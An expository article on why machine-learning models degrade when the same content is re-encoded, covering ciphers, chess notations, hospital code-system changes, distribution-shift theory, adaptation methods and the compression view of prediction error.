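# Why trained models fail when the representation of their data changes

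## What does it mean for the representation of data to change?

Machine-learning systems make predictions from data, which always comes in some code, such as letters, pixels, numbered database columns or the symbols of a notation. The representation changes when the same content appears in a different code and some map relates the old inputs to the new ones. For example, a hospital's new record-keeping software may give heart rate a new item number, or someone may write to a chatbot in cipher. Trained systems often do badly after such a change, even when no information has been lost.

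### The basic vocabulary

A predictor is a function that takes an input and returns a guess, usually as probabilities, such as how likely a photograph is to show a cat or how likely each word is to come next in a sentence. A learning procedure trains a predictor by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its guesses fit a large set of examples. The hypothesis space is the set of all functions the procedure could produce.

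The training distribution is the source of those examples. It determines which inputs appear, how often, and with what labels (the right answers). The test distribution is the source of the inputs the predictor receives after training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates a mismatch between the two with a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then used on cartoons. The book calls this covariate shift, in which the frequencies of inputs change but the relation between each input and its label stays the same. This is not a representation change, because no rule turns each training photograph into one particular cartoon.

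Most experiments on representation change concern large language models, which are neural networks (layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable weights) that predict text. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of their training, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained network further on a smaller set of data, usually for a narrower purpose. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts examples of a task or a code in the prompt, and the model picks up the pattern from them.

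Before these models process text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments or single characters. The model stores a vector for each token, a list of numbers called an embedding, and whatever it learned about the token in training builds on that embedding. The tokenizer can group characters in odd ways. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models and chess, shows a position in standard text notation where two neighbouring black pawns, "pp", form one token. When spaces separate the characters, the same pawns become two tokens.

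### Three examples

Replacing each letter in "the cat sat" with the next one in the alphabet gives "uif dbu tbu". Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly, but to a model trained on ordinary English, the two strings have little in common. The word "the" is almost certainly a single token with a well-trained embedding, while "uif" probably splits into fragments whose embeddings reflect the other text they appeared in.

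The same computation can also be written in different programming languages. In Python, `sum(x**2 for x in X)` adds up the squares of the numbers in a list X. In APL, a terse language from the 1960s, `+/X*2` does the same, so an ideal predictor of outputs would score equally on both. A predictor that had seen only Python would have trouble with APL, and some of its habits would mislead it, because a single asterisk means multiplication in Python and raising to a power in APL.

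The third example is a chess position, which one can draw as a diagram or write as text. The usual text code is Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), in which the starting position is `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`. The string lists the board row by row, with lowercase letters for Black, capitals for White and digits for runs of empty squares. It then gives the side to move, the castling rights and a few counters. A diagram carries nearly the same content, but it need not show whether a player may still castle.

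*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,200 multiple-choice questions from chess, chemistry, music and graph theory, each answerable from a picture alone or from text alone. GPT-5, a leading model that year, gave the same answer to both versions 62.7% of the time. It was right on 80.4% of the text versions and 63.2% of the picture versions. Two test-takers answering independently with those scores would agree on roughly 53% of the questions, so the shared content raised agreement by only about 10 percentage points.

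A language model can also give different answers when the same chess position is written in two ways. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) had six models score 500 positions twice, once from FEN notation and once from a prose description that contained everything in the FEN. They counted two scores as consistent if they were within 300 centipawns of each other, or three pawns' worth of advantage. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of positions and Grok 4.1 Fast on 54.2%. Each model was given each input once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. Positions that a model left unscored also lowered its consistency rate.

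This is a mild test because neither code is unusual. *ChessQA* (2025), a benchmark of chess understanding, notes that FEN is so common online that it is almost certainly in models' training data. The same six models did far worse when Hu and colleagues rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees, which relabels every square but should not change the position's value. At most 10.6% of the pairs of original and rotated boards were consistent. The models returned no score for 1,367 rotated positions, and in 818 of those cases the stated reason was an extra king, although every board had one king of each colour. The comparison with the prose test is rough because the boards were artificial and, in 223 of the 500 pairs, the rotation also removed castling rights.

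### Re-encodings and changes in the variables recorded

Suppose an input is *x* in the old code and *z* in the new one, and *g* is the map between them, so that *z* = *g*(*x*). If *g* never maps two different inputs to the same output, it has an inverse *g*⁻¹, called the translation map, and the change is a re-encoding. The letter cipher and the step from FEN to a complete prose description are both re-encodings. If *f* was a good predictor on the old data, then *f*(*g*⁻¹(*z*)) is exactly as good on the new data. A good predictor for the new code therefore exists whenever there was one for the old code, but it is still an open question whether a given learner can find it and what resources that would take.

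The other kind is a change in the variables recorded. Nobody can undo it exactly, because the new data merges, splits or drops what the old data distinguished. For example, in October 2015 the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list of codes that hospitals and insurers use for diagnoses. The list grew from about 14,500 codes to about 70,000.

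Some entries only got a new code. Salmonella meningitis went from 003.21 to A02.21, and the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), the official guide to translating between the two lists, maps each code to the other. The new list merged other entries. The old list had seven codes for a primary tuberculosis infection, depending on how doctors had confirmed it, such as 010.93 if they found the bacilli under the microscope and 010.94 if they grew them in culture. All seven became A15.7.

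Suppose that 30% of the microscopy patients and 10% of the culture patients later needed a certain treatment, and that the groups were the same size. For a patient from either group whose record now has the code A15.7, the best forecast from the code is 20%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. More training can't fix this, because the data no longer show which group the patient belongs to.

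The guide also includes splits, such as the old code for microscopic blood in the urine, which corresponds to three new ones. The new list divides other categories by a different criterion. For example, spotting in pregnancy used to be classified by episode of care and is now classified by trimester.

The patients changed little when the codes changed. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, which covers about 22 million insured people a month from 2010 through 2017, found that 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes in the month of the switch, while age, sex and insurance type hardly changed. It also grouped diagnoses into 17 broad chapters and found small breaks in 11 of them but no large jumps.

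Predictive models still performed worse when the codes changed. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a network to forecast heart failure and stroke on records up to the end of 2013. Its performance declined slowly, then dropped sharply between October and December 2015, even though they had translated the old codes into the new ones with the official mappings and kept only the first three characters of each. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, found a similar pattern in hospital records from 2008 to 2019. They trained a separate set of models on each year to predict death in hospital. By most measures, the models did best on years from the same side of the switch as their training data, even with the codes grouped into shared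 chapters. Neither experiment can show how much of the loss comes from merged and redivided categories and how much from new habits among the people who assign the codes.

The two kinds of change raise different questions. A re-encoding preserves all the information, so the questions are why prediction gets worse at all and why some encodings are harder to learn than others. Ciphers, altered vocabularies and unfamiliar programming languages mostly raise these questions, as do attempts to help a model with tools or examples in the prompt. When the recorded variables change, the first question is how much of the old data anyone can recover, which means asking when translation is possible and what it requires. A move from text to images or sound usually involves both kinds of change, as in the example of the missing castling rights.

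### Two ways to fail

When people report that a model "fails" on a new representation, they may mean that the function it has already learned no longer works on the new data. They may instead mean that training from scratch on the new data requires more examples or computation than training on the old data did, or never reaches the same performance.

A learned function can fail when a hospital changes its software. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its system for storing intensive-care records, and every measurement got a new item number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used 21,877 stays from these units to train models that predict, from the first 24 hours, whether a patient will die there. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability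 that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived (random guessing scores 0.5).

On the raw item numbers, a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, lost as much as 0.29 because some trees split on columns, such as 211, that were now empty. When the researchers grouped the 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that 211 and 220045 fed the same input, the largest loss was 0.06. The grouping also pooled three sorts of glucose test and reduced the share of missing values, so translating the item numbers probably does not account for the whole gain.

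The forest should learn as well from the new codes alone as it did from the old ones, given equally many records, because column names don't affect how a random forest learns. Nestor and colleagues retrained their models every year on all earlier records, and most were slow to recover. That says little about learning from scratch, because the training data still included years of older patients with nothing in the new columns. Some changes of representation do make learning harder. If the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, a network designed to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels will fail with its old weights and also learn more slowly with fresh ones.

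A new representation can be easier to learn from without improving a model that is already trained. Tang and colleagues suspected that tokens such as "PP", for two adjacent white pawns, were hurting models on chess questions, so they forced the tokenizer of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, to give each pawn its own token. Accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They guess that separating the pawns helped about as much as the unfamiliar tokens hurt, because the model had learned what "PP" means as a unit. They did not train a model on the separate tokens, which would be necessary to test whether separation helps.

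The older literature dealt almost entirely with learning. Cohen (1990), in *An Analysis of Representation Shift in Concept Learning*, analysed what happens when one changes the representation of the training examples from which a program learns a concept. Cohen argued that such a change alters the space over which learning takes place, and therefore calls for a new hypothesis space and probably a new learning algorithm. Cohen treated the change as a design decision, and one aim of the paper was to provide a procedure for choosing the most suitable shift, based on what one already knows about the problem. Benjamin, in *Change of Representation and Inductive Bias*, a volume that grew out of a 1988 workshop, describes the trade-off behind such choices. A program has too many candidates to consider if its language for hypotheses is too rich, but may be unable to express any acceptable answer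 if the language is too poor.

Cohen's point needs some adjustment for a language model, because the input space does not visibly change. Any string of characters, including ciphertext, is a legal input, so the model runs without an error and returns probabilities as usual, though they may be bad.

In-context learning also makes the two failures harder to distinguish, because the model's weights are fixed but the function they define can learn from the prompt. A model given twenty solved examples of a cipher may still fail, either because nothing it learned from English applies to the ciphertext or because twenty examples were too few for it to work out the table. A single accuracy figure cannot separate these causes, but an experimenter might be able to by also providing the full table or steadily adding examples.

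## How does a change of representation differ from covariate shift?

Machine-learning researchers usually classify a change in data by which part of a probability distribution it alters. Covariate shift fits clearly into this scheme, but a change of representation does not, because the same recoding can count as different kinds of shift depending on which symbols the new code uses.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

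Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of drawing input *x* with label *y* from the old data, and let *q*(*x*, *y*) be the same probability for the new data. We can factor *p*(*x*, *y*) as *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the input times the probability of the label given that input, or as *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*). We can factor *q*(*x*, *y*) in the same two ways.

In covariate shift, the input frequencies *p*(*x*) change but *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Suppose 20% of the patients in a training set are over 65, and a hospital where half the patients are over 65 then uses the model. If patients with the same record face the same risk in both groups, this is pure covariate shift.

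In label shift, the label frequencies *p*(*y*) change but *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, more patients have flu during an epidemic, but flu still causes the same symptoms. A patient with a cough is then more likely to have flu, so *p*(*y* | *x*) usually changes too.

Concept shift is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), whatever the cause. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which changed the label of a patient with a reading of 135/85.

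Federici, Tomioka and Forré, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, measure both covariate shift and concept shift in bits. When the old and new data are mixed in equal parts, the total shift is the amount of information that an example's input and label together give about which of the two it came from. This total is the sum of the covariate shift, which is the information the input gives alone, and the concept shift, which is the information the label adds once the input is known.

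### Recoding a distribution

In a representation change, the new data contains *g*(*x*) wherever the old data would have contained *x*. If *g* is a re-encoding, then *q*(*g*(*x*), *y*) = *p*(*x*, *y*), so *q*(*y* | *g*(*x*)) = *p*(*y* | *x*). The condition for covariate shift is similar, *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*), but it means that each input keeps its label probabilities, whereas a re-encoding transfers them from *x* to *g*(*x*). The original string *x* may now mean something else or nothing at all.

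If *g* merges inputs, the merged input's label probability is the average of theirs, weighted by how common each one is. The 20% forecast for the merged tuberculosis code A15.7 was based on equal numbers of microscopy patients (30% risk) and culture patients (10%). If microscopy patients later make up 80% of the group, the merged code's risk rises to 26%, although the risk for each kind of patient is unchanged. This would be covariate shift in the old codes, but it is concept shift in the new code because the same input now has a different label probability. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out more generally, in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, that covariate shift in the original variables is guaranteed to remain covariate shift after a mapping only if the mapping is invertible.

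### A case with two bits

A small example shows how a re-encoding differs from covariate shift. The content is two independent fair coin flips, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and the label is *a*. The old code lists *a*, then *b*. One new code swaps the order, and another keeps the order but writes k for 0 and m for 1.

| *a*, *b* | Label | Old code | Swapped code | Renamed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
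| 0, 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 | kk |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 01 | 10 | km |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 10 | 01 | mk |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | mm |

A predictor that returns the first bit is always right on the old code. On the swapped code, it is right on 00 and 11 but wrong on 01 and 10, so its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance. Each of the four strings still appears a quarter of the time, so the input distribution hasn't changed, and monitoring the inputs would not reveal the swap.

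How the same predictor handles a k in the renamed code depends on details of its construction that never mattered before. If the predictor returns 1 when it finds a 1 and returns 0 otherwise, it will answer 0 every time and again be right on half the inputs. *p*(*y* | *x*) is undefined for the renamed strings because the old data never contained them. As Federici and colleagues note, training guarantees nothing about predictions for such inputs without further assumptions.

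By their measure, the swapped code produces only concept shift and the renamed code only covariate shift. With the swapped code, an input alone gives no information about which data set it came from, so the covariate shift is zero. Adding the label identifies the data set for 01 and 10 but not for 00 and 11, so the concept shift averages half a bit. With the renamed code, the input alone identifies the data set, so there is one bit of covariate shift and no concept shift. Yet both codes carry the same content, and anyone with the table could translate either one.

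### Why reweighting fails

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, in which each old training example counts in proportion to *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). In the hospital example, patients over 65 would get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and younger ones a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If *ℓ*(*x*) is a predictor's average loss on input *x*, its weighted loss on the old data is

Σ *p*(*x*) · [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] · *ℓ*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · *ℓ*(*x*),

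which is its loss on the new data. So one can train for the new hospital with labels from the old one.

The calculation requires *ℓ*(*x*) to be the same under the old and new distributions, which is true if *p*(*y* | *x*) has not changed. It also requires *p*(*x*) to be above zero wherever *q*(*x*) is. Even when the second condition holds, Johansson and colleagues point out that the estimates have high variance if *p*(*x*) is very small for some of the new inputs, because a few old examples then get very large weights.

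The swapped code violates the first condition. Every weight is (1/4)/(1/4) = 1, so reweighted training is the same as ordinary training. The weighted estimate of the predictor's error on the new data is 0%, but the true error is 50%.

The renamed code violates the second condition. Every old example gets a weight of zero because its string never appears in the new data, so the weighted loss is zero for every predictor and gives no basis for choosing among them. For the new strings, computing the ratio requires dividing by zero.

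### Bounds on the error

There is also a body of theory, known as domain adaptation, about how much worse a predictor can do on new data. Its best-known result is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. In the form that Johansson and colleagues give, it applies to any function *h* in a hypothesis space *H* with two possible labels:

new error of *h* ≤ old error of *h* + *d* + *λ*.

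For any two functions in *H*, we can compare how often they disagree on the old inputs with how often they disagree on the new ones. The largest difference over all pairs is *d*, which we can estimate without labels because it depends only on the inputs. The other term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new data that any single function in *H* can achieve.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the function that achieves *λ*. On the new data, the error of *h* is at most the error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most *d* higher than their rate of disagreement on the old data. On the old data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. Johansson and colleagues state the theorem for covariate shift, but no step requires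 *p*(*y* | *x*) to stay the same, so the theorem also covers re-encodings.

The code determines which term grows. Let *H* contain every function on the strings. For the swapped code, *d* is zero because the inputs have the same distribution. But any function that labels 01 correctly in one code mislabels it in the other, and the same is true of 10, so *λ* is 1/2. The bound for the first-bit predictor is 0 + 0 + 1/2, which equals its new error.

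For the renamed code, one function could handle all eight strings correctly, so *λ* is zero. But two functions can agree on every old string and disagree on every new one, so *d* is 1. The bound is then an error of at most 100%, which is true of any predictor.

This matters in practice because many adaptation methods try to make both the old error and some version of *d* small by looking for features that predict the old labels and have the same distribution in the old and new data. On the swapped code, the first-bit predictor meets both requirements perfectly. Only *λ* reflects the failure, and nobody can calculate *λ* without labels for the new data.

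Johansson and colleagues construct a similar example from pure covariate shift. The inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 in the upper half. The old points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, and the new ones in the upper right and lower left. On the old data, a point is in the upper half exactly when it is on the left, so a predictor can use either coordinate. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both data sets. The two predictors therefore look equally good by every available measure, but on the new points the vertical one is always right and the horizontal one always wrong. We can't tell from unlabelled data which predictor to use without a further assumption.

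Inputs that never overlap also make concept shift hard to measure. Theorists usually take the average difference between the old and new labelling functions at the same input, but *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this average can take any value when some inputs occur in only one of the data sets. The paper instead compares labels at *nearby* inputs, which it pairs using optimal transport. This method looks for the plan that moves probability from the old distribution to the new one with the smallest total of amount moved times distance. A small extra penalty favours plans that spread probability out and guarantees a single best plan. The covariate shift is the total of amount moved times distance under that plan. The concept shift is the average difference between the labels of the old and new inputs that the plan pairs up.

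Chen and Xia then prove that the new error is at most the old error plus a multiple of each shift. The multiple for covariate shift depends on how steeply the predictor's output can change as its input changes, and both multiples depend on the loss function. Unlike *λ*, both shifts have definite values that one can estimate from samples, although estimating the concept shift requires labelled examples from the new data. In one test, they trained a network on 60 families of enzymes to predict a temperature at which enzymes change state, then applied it to 120 other families. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the true errors, and the concept shift between families was large. On pictures in different artistic styles, the bounds were looser but still rose and fell with the error.

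In the two-bit example, if we leave out the small penalty, the optimal plan for the swapped code moves nothing, so the covariate shift is zero and the concept shift is 1/2, as before. For the renamed code, the bound is useful only if the chosen distance between old and new strings already contains the translation. If every new string is equally far from every old one, all plans move the data equally far, and the penalty selects the plan that pairs every old string with every new one. Half of those pairs have different labels, so the bound is at least 1/2, which is no better than guessing. If the distance instead puts km close to 01, mk close to 10 and so on, the plan pairs each string with its translation and the concept shift almost disappears.

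### Methods built on a map

Some researchers assume that a map relates the old inputs to the new ones. Courty and colleagues used optimal transport to adapt classifiers, supposing that an unknown transformation had moved the inputs without affecting their labels. They found a transport plan that moved the inputs little overall, applied it to the labelled old examples and trained a new classifier on the results. This makes sense if the true transformation moves the inputs as little as possible, as a slight change in lighting might. On the swapped code, the method would leave every example in place and train the same bad predictor again. This is partly because the example is perfectly symmetrical. If *b* were 1 nine times out of ten, we could tell from the frequencies alone that the bits had changed places.

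*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) studies changes in the instrument that produces the data, such as a new scanner or camera. Eastwood and colleagues suppose that each example has underlying content *L*, such as the shapes and positions of the objects in a scene, and that the environment *E* turns it into the observed input, *X* = *m*_E(*L*). If both the old and new versions of *m* are invertible, undoing the old one and applying the new one gives the map *g*. Eastwood and colleagues do not require invertibility, since blurring an image can destroy detail. They call a change a measurement shift if recovering the features the model extracted before the change is enough to restore its performance.

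This definition leaves out cases where the model needs new features. The example of concept shift is a standard collection of office photographs, in which "desk chair" refers to rather different objects in the old and new sets.

One method for adapting a model to a new instrument splits the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. Before deployment, it saves a histogram of each feature's values on the training data. When unlabelled images arrive from the new instrument, it adjusts the extractor until the histograms match the saved ones, and leaves the classifier unchanged. It adjusts the earliest layers first and gradually allows later ones to change. In one network, an early filter had learned to detect horizontal edges in white characters on black. When shown pink characters on green, it responded to similar patterns of light and dark but no longer picked out horizontal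 edges. Matching the histograms largely restored the filter's original function.

On a set of corrupted handwritten characters with 47 classes, the original network's accuracy was 89.4% on clean images and 29.5% on corrupted ones. The method raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 86.1%, almost as high as the 86.8% from training on labelled corrupted images. On the hardest corruption, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 84.6%. In a second test, on detecting tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes, a network with 99.3% accuracy at the hospital whose images it was trained on averaged 55.8% at four other hospitals, and 89.7% after adaptation.

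A much simpler method achieved most of the gain on the tumour images. Recomputing the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its internal signals brought accuracy to 84.0%, which suggests that much of the damage came from a change in overall colour or contrast. The same method reached only 46.2% on the characters, so it does not work well on all data. Eastwood and colleagues also used some labelled new images to choose between versions of their models. This is common in the field, but a hospital with no labels could not do it.

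The method relies on the new images having most of the structure of the old ones. It compares the features one at a time, which Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge may not recover how the features vary together. In the two-bit example, if the features are the first and second bits, all the histograms already match, so the method has nothing to adjust.

Other authors have given changes of this kind their own category in wider classifications. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal complain that researchers apply "out-of-distribution" to any difference between two distributions, and so overestimate their progress. They propose four narrower types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. The name "transformed" suits a representation change well.

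In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates the state of the world from what the program observes of it, so the rule that produces observations from states can change while the world and the rewards stay the same. The paper lists this rule as one of five possible sources of shift. The others are the starting states, the way the program's choices become actions, the dynamics of the environment and the rewards. None of the studies selected for comparison had tested a change in the observation rule. In the paper's comparison, methods that coped well with one source often did worse than other methods on another, so a method's record on different dynamics, for example, is poor evidence of how it would handle a new representation.

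### Is it only an extreme covariate shift?

One might object that the distinction is unnecessary because a representation change is just covariate shift so severe that the old and new inputs no longer overlap. The renamed code seems to support this objection. A single list can give the correct labels for all eight strings, old and new. Only the frequencies of the strings change, while the list stays the same, which is the definition of covariate shift.

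The swapped code causes no covariate shift by any measure, yet the predictor's accuracy still drops from 100% to 50%. Ordinary ciphers cause some covariate shift and also change what some familiar inputs mean. Moving every letter three places along the alphabet turns "the" into "wkh", which a model trained on English will rarely have seen, but it also turns "cold" into "frog". A model that reads this "frog" as an animal makes the same sort of mistake as the first-bit predictor.

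"Covariate shift" correctly describes the renamed code, but it omits the most helpful fact, which is that the new inputs are the old ones rewritten. Suppose there are 20 fair bits instead of two, one of them is the label, and the new code both shuffles the positions and renames the symbols. There are now about a million possible strings, none of which appeared in the old data. Someone who knows only that the inputs have shifted has no grounds for inferring one string's label from another's. But if they also know how the new code was made, they only need to find which of the 20 positions holds the label and which of the two symbols means 1. That leaves 40 possibilities, and ten random labelled examples will identify the right one more than 95% of the time.

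The objection includes an important point: the existence of a map is not very informative by itself. If two sets each contain a million equally likely strings, and half the labels in each set are 1, then some one-to-one map between them preserves every label. This is true even if the second set's labels came from coin flips, but writing down the map could take a table with a million lines. We save effort when we already have the map or know that it belongs to a small family, such as shuffles and renamings.

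### When a hospital changed its record system

The 2008 change of item numbers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center was similar to the renamed code. Records from before and after the change would differ even for patients in identical condition. Reweighting the old patients could not have helped a model that used the renumbered items, because practically none of their records looked like the new ones.

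In a 2017 study, Gong, Naumann and colleagues tested how well a trained model performs after this change. Naumann (2018) describes the study in detail in *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks*. They trained logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, on records from one system and applied it to the other without retraining. The inputs were counts of each kind of event in a patient's first 24 hours of intensive care. They deliberately left out the measured values, so the inputs showed that staff had recorded a blood pressure but not what it was. Every model also received a standard severity score.

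A program translated between the systems using the short description that accompanies each item. It searched these descriptions for terms in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, and replaced each item with the concepts it found. For example, "Ankle brachial index left" became one concept for the index and another for "left". This method did not require any patients to appear in both systems.

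The old system had 5,875 items that were common enough to use, and the new one had 2,438. The two shared 2,118 items, largely because laboratory tests and prescriptions had similar codes in both. Only 36% of the old system's items had a counterpart in the new one, but after the translation, 56% of the old system's concepts had one.

One task was to predict which patients would stay in intensive care for more than 11.3 days. With a day's gap between the data and the forecast period, a model trained on all the old item codes had an AUROC of 0.70 on the new system. A model trained only on the codes that the systems shared scored 0.74, and one trained on the translated concepts scored 0.77. Leaving out the codes that would be empty in the new system, which requires no translation, therefore accounted for 0.04 of the 0.07 improvement, and using the concepts added the other 0.03.

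The gains were smaller for predicting death in hospital, at 0.01 or a little more. When the model stayed within one system, the translation lowered the AUROC by no more than about 0.008. Naumann attributes some of the remaining mismatch to the old system's free-text descriptions, which had typing errors and inconsistent abbreviations that the program could not always resolve.

Nestor and colleagues instead used clinicians' knowledge to group the items by hand. Unlike Gong's team, they kept the measured values and retrained the models each year. Besides the random forest, they tried logistic regression and two recurrent networks, which process the 24 hours in order. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC, relative to the first test year, for predictions of death in intensive care.

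| Model | Raw item numbers | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Recurrent network (GRU-D) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

All four models did better with the concepts, but by very different amounts, and the LSTM still lost 0.13. When Nestor and colleagues replaced the hand-made groups with automatic ones like those Gong's team had used, logistic regression and the GRU-D held up to some extent, but the other two models did not recover. Principal component analysis, a purely statistical method that compresses many columns into a few using the correlations between them, did worse still, with lower scores than the raw items. That is not surprising, because columns 211 and 220045 both contain heart rates but staff never fill in both for the same patient. The two columns therefore have no useful correlation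 to show that they are the same measurement, and that knowledge had to come from outside the data.

Grouping may work less well when the new system also divides things up differently. For example, when diagnosis codes changed in 2015, grouping them into shared chapters did not remove the break that Fernández-Narro and colleagues found. Using such broad chapters to match the two lists also loses detail.

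The usual way of testing medical models would have hidden most of the problem in Boston. Public versions of these records disguise the dates, so researchers generally mix all the years and hold out a random sample for testing. A model tested this way has already been trained on many records from both systems. When Nestor and colleagues used a random sample, the random forest's AUROC on raw item numbers was 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when they trained it only on earlier years. With the clinical concepts, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

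## If no information is lost, why does prediction get worse?

Swapping two bits loses no information, yet it cut the first-bit predictor's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Information theory lets us measure in bits how much worse the predictions get, because any predictor that gives probabilities can also compress files, and worse predictions make the files longer. The information in the data sets a minimum average file size, which re-encoding does not change. How close a predictor comes to that minimum depends on how well its probabilities match the data in the encoding it receives.

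### How a predictor compresses a file

Arithmetic coding turns a message into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose a predictor always assigns a probability of 0.9 to *a* and 0.1 to *b*, and we want to encode "aab".

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1, and give the lower 90% to *a* and the upper 10% to *b*. The first symbol is *a*, so keep 0 to 0.9.
2. Divide that interval in the same proportions, at 0.81. The second symbol is *a*, so keep 0 to 0.81.
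3. Divide again, at 0.729. The third symbol is *b*, so keep 0.729 to 0.81.
4. Write enough binary digits to stay inside this interval whatever digits might follow. The digits 11000 are enough, because every binary fraction that begins 0.11000 lies between 0.75 and 0.78125.

A decoder with the same predictor starts from 0.75 and repeats the divisions. The number is below 0.9, so the first symbol is *a*. It is below 0.81, so the second is also *a*, and above 0.729, so the third is *b*. The decoder also needs either the message's length or a symbol that marks its end. The probabilities can change at every step, as a language model's do, as long as the decoder can compute them from the symbols it has already recovered.

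The final interval has a width of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, which is the probability the predictor gave to the whole message. Each halving of the width requires about one more binary digit, so a message with probability *P* takes about log₂(1/*P*) bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact length as this number rounded up, plus one. The overhead is therefore less than two bits for a message of any length. That is significant for "aab", which takes five bits when we could have written it in three, but negligible for a message as long as a book.

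Because *P* is the product of the probabilities of the individual symbols, log₂(1/*P*) is the sum of their log losses. Language models learn by minimising this sum, so training one to predict is the same as training it to compress. A compressor can also be used to predict. If adding the letter *e* to a text makes the compressed file three bits longer, we can treat the compressor as having given *e* a probability of 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used the compression program gzip as a predictor in this way.

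### The cost of the wrong probabilities

Let *q*(*x*) be the true probability of message *x*, and *π*(*x*) the predictor's probability for it. Ignoring the small overhead, the average code length is Σ *q*(*x*) log₂[1/*π*(*x*)]. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) inside the logarithm splits it into two parts:

Σ *q*(*x*) log₂[1/*π*(*x*)] = Σ *q*(*x*) log₂[1/*q*(*x*)] + Σ *q*(*x*) log₂[*q*(*x*)/*π*(*x*)].

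The first part is the entropy of the source, which doesn't depend on the predictor. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy. The second part is the excess code length, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the predictor. It is zero when the predictor's probabilities match the source's and positive otherwise. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses the same derivation to explain why compressing well requires predicting well.

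For a re-encoding *g* of old data with probabilities *p*(*x*), *q*(*g*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*), so the new data has the same list of probabilities as the old, attached to different strings. The entropy depends only on the list, so it stays the same. (If the new code makes messages shorter or longer, the entropy per symbol changes, but the entropy per message does not.)

The divergence compares probabilities string by string, so it can change a great deal. If the predictor was perfect on the old code, its excess code length on the new one is

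Σ *p*(*x*) log₂[*p*(*x*)/*p*(*g*(*x*))].

This is how much lower, in bits, the old predictor's log probability is on average for the recoded message than for the original. If *x* is "the" and *g*(*x*) is "wkh", the difference will be large. The average is infinite if the predictor gives a recoded message zero probability, as might happen with the renamed two-bit code, where k and m replaced 0 and 1. Language models normally avoid this by giving every token a nonzero probability.

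### The smallest case

Suppose a source produces independent symbols, 90% of them *a* and 10% *b*. A predictor with the right probabilities uses 0.152 bits for each *a* and 3.322 bits for each *b*. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per symbol, which is the entropy of the source.

If someone swaps the two symbols, 90% of the data is now *b*, and the same predictor averages 0.1 × 0.152 + 0.9 × 3.322 = 3.005 bits per symbol. The entropy is still 0.469 bits, so the predictor uses 2.536 more bits per symbol than necessary. Writing *a* as 0 and *b* as 1 takes one bit per symbol without a model, so the compressed file is about three times as long as the uncompressed one.

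The damage depends on how confident the predictor was:

| Probability of the commoner symbol | Bits per symbol before the swap | Bits per symbol after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 1.088 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 3.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 6.578 |

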